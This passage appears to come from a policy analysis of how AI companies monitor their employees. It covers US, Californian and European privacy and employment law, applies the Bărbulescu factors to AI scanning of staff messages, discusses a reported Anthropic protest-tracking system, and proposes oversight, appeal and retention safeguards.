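OpenAI's security staff can also receive complaints and lead investigations. This makes sense when a laptop is stolen but is awkward when the complaint is about the security team. The policy requires a check for conflicts of interest before OpenAI assigns a report, but AIWI says it is unclear how independent even the compliance team is.

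### What the law lets employers monitor

US federal law gives employers a lot of freedom to monitor staff. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages but makes exceptions for consent and for the service provider. A company can therefore generally read messages on its own systems, especially if staff have accepted a policy that allows it. A few states, including New York, require written notice of monitoring. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to spy on staff who are organising or discussing their working conditions, though it doesn't protect managers.

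California law is stricter. Recording a confidential conversation requires everyone's consent, and the state constitution protects privacy against companies as well as the government. Under the state's consumer privacy law, employees of larger companies can find out what data their employer collects about them. Rules that took effect in January 2026 require companies to assess the risks of using software to infer traits such as reliability from systematic observation of employees, a description that seems to fit insider-risk scores. The privacy law also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, but employees generally can't sue over a breach of that limit, so they depend on the state to enforce it.

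European employers need a lawful reason to monitor staff under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and consent rarely qualifies because employees can't freely refuse. Employers must collect no more data than they need, tell staff about the monitoring, and assess the risks before starting any that is intrusive. In Germany, a works council elected by employees must normally agree to technology that can monitor them. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a company €40,000 for using software that measured employees' inactivity and took regular screenshots. These rules protect staff in AI companies' European offices but not their colleagues in California.

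### Testing AI review of all messages against Bărbulescu

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights listed six factors for national courts to consider when an employee challenges monitoring. The employer had produced 45 pages of Bogdan Bărbulescu's messages from an account he had opened to answer customers, including some to his brother and fiancée. An AI company with 5,000 staff could have a model read all their messages for signs of leaks or disloyalty.

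| Factor | How the AI review would do |
|---|---|
| Clear notice before monitoring starts | Could pass, if the company explains what the model reads and why |
| Extent of monitoring and degree of intrusion | Poorly: it covers the content of everyone's messages, all the time |
| Legitimate reasons | Well for staff who handle weights or key insights; poorly for most others, because reading content needs a stronger reason than recording who wrote to whom |
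| Less intrusive methods | Poorly for weights, which access logs and data limits protect better; somewhat better for insights |
| Consequences for the employee | Depends on whether a flag leads to a quiet check or a dismissal |
| Safeguards | Depends on who can open a flagged message, and with whose approval |

Using software to scan every employee's messages would probably fail a legal challenge in Europe, because the review is so broad and narrower alternatives exist. A search of only the few channels that discussed a leaked document would have a much better chance of surviving one. The company could argue that software intrudes less than a person does, since nobody sees most of the messages. But if 5,000 employees each send 100 messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, analysts may still have to open about 500 innocent messages every day.

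The European Court of Human Rights doesn't always side with employees. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras at its checkouts without telling staff. The shop had good reason to suspect serious theft, and the filming lasted only ten days. An AI company that found an unexplained copy of its weights could make a similar case for briefly and secretly monitoring the people who had access to them.

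### Emotions, lie detectors and national origin

Some vendors may offer to spot disgruntled employees by their faces or voices. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, which includes facial expressions and the way someone types. Software that infers anger from the text of a message is not covered by the ban, though the GDPR still applies.

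The United States has no similar federal ban, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors, including devices that analyse stress in the voice. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as one caused by industrial espionage, can ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer reasonably suspects them. Routinely testing everyone who handles weights would normally be illegal unless Congress changed the law.

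In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin, so a company can't keep an engineer away from the weights because their parents came from China. The law makes an exception if a federal statute or executive order sets a national security requirement for the job, but a company's own security concerns aren't enough.

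Citizenship is less protected. Title VII doesn't ban citizenship rules unless their purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An immigration law forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, but it doesn't give people on temporary visas that protection. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly used export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

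### Anthropic's tracking of protests

A security team set up to stop one threat may start looking for others. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. A security manager said on a podcast that the alert service Samdesk had given the company an hour's warning that a protest would start early, and that the team then took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. An August job advertisement listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

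Anthropic did not answer the Prospect's request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said the process helped to catch escalation early.

Anthropic does face real threats. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that Anthropic called the police about a man who had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". Police did not arrest the man, who said he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor, expressed some sympathy for Anthropic, which could be liable if it ignored a real threat. But he warned that AI companies will feel pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets.

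The investigation shows that Anthropic's security work covers lawful protest as well as violence, but not that the company used its insider-risk tools on protesters or looked for activists among its own staff. Avoiding a protest is fairly harmless, and "pre-crime" is the Prospect's term, though the podcast included talk of "predictive" security. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had opened files on people who had threatened nobody. The company could clarify whether it does this by publishing its criteria for a "person of interest".

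### Checks on the people who monitor

A company could start by writing down the purposes of its monitoring, such as preventing the theft of weights and important insights. It would forbid using the records to find out who contacted a regulator, joined a union or criticised an executive. The company can publish these purposes but not its methods, and record the reason for each change to them. This would address most of the concern security staff may have that threats change and that thieves could learn from a precise list what nobody is watching.

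A company could keep its analysts from reading employees' messages to regulators, lawyers and the internal reporting line. A spy might then disguise a theft as a complaint, but the company can still limit the size of these messages, since reporting a concern to a regulator doesn't require sending two terabytes of weights. If a transfer looks suspicious, an outside lawyer could examine it and tell the company who sent it and what it contained only if it proved to be a theft.

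Someone outside the security team should approve the reason, the dates and the kinds of record before anyone searches a named person's records. This strengthens the practice of opening logs only for cause, because investigators would no longer decide for themselves whether they have cause. Approval takes time, and each extra person who knows about an investigation might warn the suspect. To reduce the harm from delay, the company could immediately suspend the suspect's access to the weights and preserve the records, then wait up to a day for permission to read them. Two or three trained approvers would be enough, and a board member could decide cases that involve senior executives.

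Employees who lose their access or their jobs need a way to appeal. Security teams will worry that explaining the evidence could expose an informant or show future spies what to avoid. An independent reviewer could see the whole file and give the employee a summary that leaves out those details. The lab can keep the employee away from the weights during the appeal, preferably on full pay, so a slow process doesn't put the model at risk.

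Deletion dates are harder to set, because deleting records early can destroy evidence like the old logs that exposed Ding. It makes sense to keep some records longer than others, for example five years for logs of access to weights but 30 days for message content, unless an investigator has a documented reason to keep the messages longer.

Finally, the company could publish how many people it investigated each year, why, how many cases it confirmed and how many appeals succeeded. A small count might tip off a suspect, and a count of zero might encourage thieves. Publishing a year late and writing "fewer than ten" for any number below ten would reduce both risks.
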